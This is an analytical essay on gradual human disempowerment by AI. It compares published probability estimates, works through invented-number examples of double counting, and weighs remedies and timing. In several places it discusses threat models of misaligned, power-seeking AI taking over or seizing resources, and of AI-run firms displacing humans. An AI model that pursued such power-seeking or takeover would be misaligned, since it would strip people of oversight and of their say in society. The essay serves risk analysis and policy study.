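It is too early to tell whether the rules work. By November the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years, so the rules have not stopped the increase. An author could also learn an explanation that an AI system had written. Still, the committee noticed that people were losing something they valued while every measure of output was going up, and within months it changed what it rewards. Christiano's critics expect this kind of correction, but his slow scenario depends on it failing.

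A conference loses little by rejecting a good paper that no human author can explain, because it hands out attention and prestige, which are scarce however many papers exist. A software company that held its code to the same standard might lose customers to a rival that didn't. So the example is encouraging mostly for institutions that can decide for themselves what counts as success, such as universities, courts and professional bodies, and less so for firms in a competitive market.

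### What would lost influence look like?

None of this evidence measures a lasting loss of collective influence. People can make poor decisions with an AI assistant's help and still influence government collectively through elections. Workers' share of income can fall while their votes count for as much as before. To measure a loss of influence, researchers would have to test whether institutions respond less to what people want as AI takes over more of the work.

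Suppose two similar cities each elect a council that promised to change who gets help with housing. One city's housing office runs on AI and the other's on human staff. Researchers could measure how long each office takes to change its decisions and how closely the new decisions match those promises. The automated office might well do better at first, since a city can update software faster than it can retrain staff. In that case, automation would have increased people's influence. People who worry about gradual disempowerment would expect this advantage to disappear as the council came to rely on the same systems to write its policies and check whether they were working.

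Permanence is harder to study, because nobody can observe in 2026 what people will be unable to undo in 2060. But an institution can measure now how hard it would be to go back. Once a year, for example, Utah could have doctors handle a month's acne prescriptions without the app, and record how long patients waited and how many doctors it had to find.

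## How likely is it, and would treating it as separate change what people should do?

There is no direct measure of lost influence, so every estimate of how likely people are to lose their influence permanently rests on judgment. The published estimates differ widely, partly because they are estimates of different things.

### What the numbers refer to

Critch gives the highest figure for the gradual route. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he saw a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first few AGI systems and die out as a result. He gave an "additional 50%" chance that people would gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI and then die out from pollution, resource depletion or war. He placed 40 of those 50 points between 2030 and 2040, with the last survivors dying by 2050.

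That leaves a 15% chance of survival. The gradual process kills everyone in about 77% (50 ÷ 65) of the futures that escape the first danger. Critch's scenario doesn't require disobedient AI. He expects 1% to 10% of people to accept an economy that no longer serves humans, and to gain power from it until machines replace them too. From talking to hundreds of colleagues, he has the impression that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel okay about causing human extinction. But for his estimate to be right, the other 90% or more of humanity must also fail to stop this minority, even though the majority starts with most of the votes, money and weapons.

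In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is "10X less likely" than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If those dangers had a 20% chance, his scenario would have a 2% chance. People living comfortably without any influence would count as disempowered in Davidson's estimate, but not as extinct in Critch's. The two also disagree about likelihood, since Davidson's ratio allows at most a 10% chance, while Critch gives 50% to a process that he thinks obedient AI would not prevent.

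Broader estimates don't isolate the gradual route. In the interview with Wiblin, recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, by any route. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question, probably largely because of who chose to attend.

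More recent surveys use definitions of catastrophe that don't fit value drift well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on answers from May and June 2026, counts an AI-related catastrophe only if more than 10% of people die within five years, which excludes a future in which everyone is healthy but nobody has any say. The median expert gave such a catastrophe a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

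Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a wider definition of catastrophe. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy. Without new safeguards, the experts put the chance at 18% for centralised power and about 17% each for competitive dynamics and misaligned AI. With "pragmatic" safeguards, these estimates fell to 11%, 7% and 9%. The survey listed the loss of human agency as a separate risk, and the experts gave it, like all the others, at least a 5% chance even with safeguards. But a $100 billion loss is far less severe than an existential catastrophe, and five years is too short for most of the gradual scenarios.

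Adding these percentages together would be a mistake. Saeri and colleagues warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated, and one disaster could belong to several categories. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely gradual disempowerment is, partly because this risk is hard to separate from that of power-seeking AI.

### Counting each future once

An example with invented numbers shows how to avoid double counting. Suppose no AI takeover happens, and there is a 20% chance that the AI systems society relies on are flawed, meaning that they serve people's interests badly but don't seek power. Harmful drift occurs in 25% of those cases and in 2% of the others. Drift through flawed AI then has a probability of 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%, and drift without it has a probability of 0.80 × 0.02, or 1.6%. The two cases don't overlap, so the total probability of drift is 6.6%.

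The 6.6% estimate for value drift already includes the 5% estimate for harm from misaligned AI, so adding them to get 11.6% would count that 5% twice. The risk can be sorted by cause, with 5% from misaligned AI and 1.6% from other causes, or by outcome, with 6.6% for value drift, but the two lists can't be combined. If takeover also had a 10% chance, drift could happen only in the remaining 90% of futures. Its overall probability would then be 5.9% (90% of 6.6%), and the total for takeover and drift would be 15.9%.

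If developers solve alignment, the flawed cases disappear and every future has the 2% risk, so the chance of drift falls from 6.6% to 2%. Someone who shares Davidson's view could point out that solving a known problem removes about 70% of the risk, while someone who agrees with Kulveit and colleagues could point out that better alignment can't reduce the remaining 2% chance of permanently losing most of the future's value. Both accept the same numbers and disagree only about how much of a risk must remain after alignment is solved for it to count as "distinct".

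They could also disagree about how large the remainder has to be to matter. Davidson's conditions require the separate version to be about as plausible as power-seeking AI or an AI-enabled coup. Krueger objected that this bar is too high and that a risk only has to be plausible enough to be worth considering, and Davidson then qualified his claim. A 2% risk, for example, could easily be too small to meet Davidson's conditions but large enough for Krueger.

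A funder can mostly ignore whether drift is called a separate risk. Suppose better institutions would halve the chance of drift whether or not alignment is solved. That would lower the chance by 3.3 percentage points, from 6.6% to 3.3%, if nobody solves alignment, but by only 1 point if somebody does. The funder's decision depends mainly on how likely alignment is to be solved and how much each kind of work costs.

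The example assumes that solving alignment leaves the 2% unchanged, which may be wrong. People would probably hand over more decisions, and sooner, to systems they had good reason to trust. If that raised the risk of drift with aligned AI from 2% to 6.6%, solving alignment would not reduce drift, though it would still help prevent takeover.

Critch avoids double counting by calling his 50% "additional", but some futures are hard to place. The discussion of the LessWrong copy of his essay includes a mixed case, in which a loss of control leads to an economy without humans. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy doubted that such an economy would ever kill everyone slowly through pollution, because technology advanced enough to run it would let someone kill everyone quickly, by accident or on purpose, long before then. If that's right, part of Critch's 50% belongs under misuse or war.

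### How drift and takeover affect each other

A co-author of the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment said in reply to a comment that the process is interesting partly because it makes takeover more likely, much as an AI race does but more generally. The co-author was not speaking for the others and admitted that the paper hardly develops this link. The catastrophe Christiano considers most likely fits this view, since it starts with AI systems that already run much of the economy and so have less left to seize.

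Governments depend on people, which has limited how badly they treat them. The same dependence could also limit the damage from misaligned AI. A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argued that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic while people are still indispensable.

Suppose people are equally likely to keep running the most important institutions or to hand them over to AI, and that the chance of takeover is 5% if they keep them and 15% if they hand them over. The overall chance of takeover is then 10%, and preventing the handover would halve it. This is a reason to give gradual disempowerment more attention even if it never caused a catastrophe by itself, but it also makes the two risks harder to separate.

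The influence also runs the other way. A near-miss with a rogue system could lead governments to put all advanced AI under a few officials, which would make takeover less likely and a permanent oligarchy more likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the related point that blocking one pathway lowers the risk from that pathway, but the effect on overall risk is largely unclear until someone has checked the alternative routes and shared weaknesses.

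### Comparing the remedies

Five kinds of remedy come up most often. Roughly, they compare as follows.

| Remedy | Effect on takeover risk | Effect on concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring human influence | Lowers it slightly, by revealing where AI acts unsupervised | Small, if the results are public |
| Limiting what AI systems may own | Probably lowers it, by keeping resources from them | May worsen it, since existing owners keep the gains |
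| Taxing AI and sharing capital | Little direct effect | Lowers it if citizens hold the assets, may worsen it if officials do |
| AI delegates for citizens | Lowers it if they are aligned, raises it if they are not | Lowers it only if everyone's delegate is about equally good |
| Faster democratic processes | Lowers it slightly, by speeding up responses to warnings | Lowers it, unless a few people control what voters see |

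Kulveit and colleagues would like statisticians to track AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, along with how many major corporate decisions AI mostly makes and how much it spends unsupervised. Duvenaud mentioned plans for a "Gradual Disempowerment Index" in the interview with Wiblin. For individuals, researchers already have a mathematical measure called empowerment, which is the amount of information a person's actions carry about what happens next. Someone with four equally likely options that lead to four different results has two bits of empowerment. If the result is the same whatever they do, they have none, even if they like it.

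*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses this measure to show a weakness of AI delegates, which is that an assistant helping one person can reduce a bystander's influence. Measures based only on which outcomes are still possible can miss this, because an outcome may remain possible while the bystander can no longer bring it about. If everyone in a town had a delegate, each might serve its own user perfectly while the users with better delegates decided everything. If a government kept the strongest models for itself, as Duvenaud expects, it would have the best delegate.

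*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes building the measure into the AI. The AI's objective would be to sustainably increase people's power, meaning their ability to attain a wide variety of goals, and to distribute it fairly. This might help against both drift and takeover, since a system that disempowered people would be failing at its task. But it could also give the system a reason to gather power on people's behalf, and the paper leaves open whether a power-seeking robot is a problem if people gain power too. The proposal also doesn't yet cover people's ability to influence one another, which is most of politics, so a population could score well on the measure and still have no say in society's direction.

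Limits on ownership would directly address firms with no human owner. Davidson would want every AI-run company to have a human as its ultimate owner, unless there were strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned. A ban on firms without human owners is probably easiest to pass now, while few people profit from them. It would not spread wealth, and it might backfire, because a misaligned system that can legally earn and own things has less reason to seize them. Kulveit and colleagues expect such restrictions to be mostly stopgaps. The more income a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries without the rule may grow faster.

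Taxes and shared capital keep money in human hands, but Duvenaud worries about how living on payments would affect a population's politics. If the total paid out is fixed, one group can gain only if another loses, so people have a reason to argue that others deserve less. Davidson's idea of giving citizens money to invest would reduce this conflict. Neither measure would do much to stop a power-seeking AI system.

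Critch prefers to rely on business interests instead. He wants to strengthen industries that serve people and can't sell to machines, such as health care, farming, education and entertainment, so that rich companies will lobby to keep humans alive and well. He chose health care for his own company partly because a rival country would find better American medicine less threatening than better American propaganda. The plan depends on these industries keeping enough money to influence policy, and if the machine economy grew much faster than they did, companies in it would outspend them on lobbying.

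Faster democratic processes might let a council correct an automated housing office within weeks instead of at the next election. But they help only if voters know what they want. Kulveit and colleagues caution that direct democracy could leave a state more exposed to harmful changes in culture, so if AI systems had persuaded a population to give up control, it could do so more quickly.

Someone worried only about takeover and concentrated power would already want several of these remedies. But they might see no need to measure people's influence over institutions that were working well, or to stop firms without owners from peacefully buying up an economy. Those two measures are the clearest practical steps that treating the gradual process as a separate problem would add.

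### Wait, or act while people have leverage?

Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that most of this work can wait. Preparing for an AI takeover or a coup is urgent because it may be too late to respond once either is visible, and powerful opponents will be resisting any response. A gradual process gives people time to see what is going wrong. They will understand the problem much better than they can now, they may have powerful AI to help them, and they will have a strong incentive to fix it if everyone is losing out. An hour of research today might therefore achieve far less than an hour in ten years.

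One reply is that people may not see the problem in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small reductions in human control of weapons might go undetected until people had given up authority. To detect them, it suggests methods such as following the same systems over many years. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people who delegate decisions lose the ability to make them, and eventually the ability to challenge them.

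Both sides could be partly right, since waiting increases knowledge but reduces leverage. Suppose a research programme has a 10% chance of finding a good remedy if it runs now and a 40% chance if it runs in ten years, and the public has an 80% chance of getting a remedy adopted today. Acting now then succeeds 8% of the time. If the public's chance falls to 40% in ten years, waiting succeeds 16% of the time, but if it falls to 10%, waiting succeeds only 4% of the time. Waiting is better as long as the public's chance stays above 20%.

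People could lose much of their leverage. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Citizens of those countries would have much less power to demand a share of AI companies or a limit on automated policing, however well they understood the problem. Davidson's hope of using AI to find a solution also depends on who has access to the best systems by then.

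Davidson agrees that the problem will be worth working on while it is happening. Krueger thinks it is already happening, and his main example is the AI race. If he is right, then by Davidson's reasoning people should start working on it now. Debating whether the problem has started is more useful than debating whether it is a distinct risk, because evidence could settle the first question.

The best time to act also differs between remedies. Designing AI delegates or a new constitution would benefit from knowing how advanced AI behaves, so much of that work can reasonably wait. Rules about who may own a company depend more on political support than on new discoveries. Measurement has to start early because an index that begins in 2036 can't show how much influence people had in 2026.
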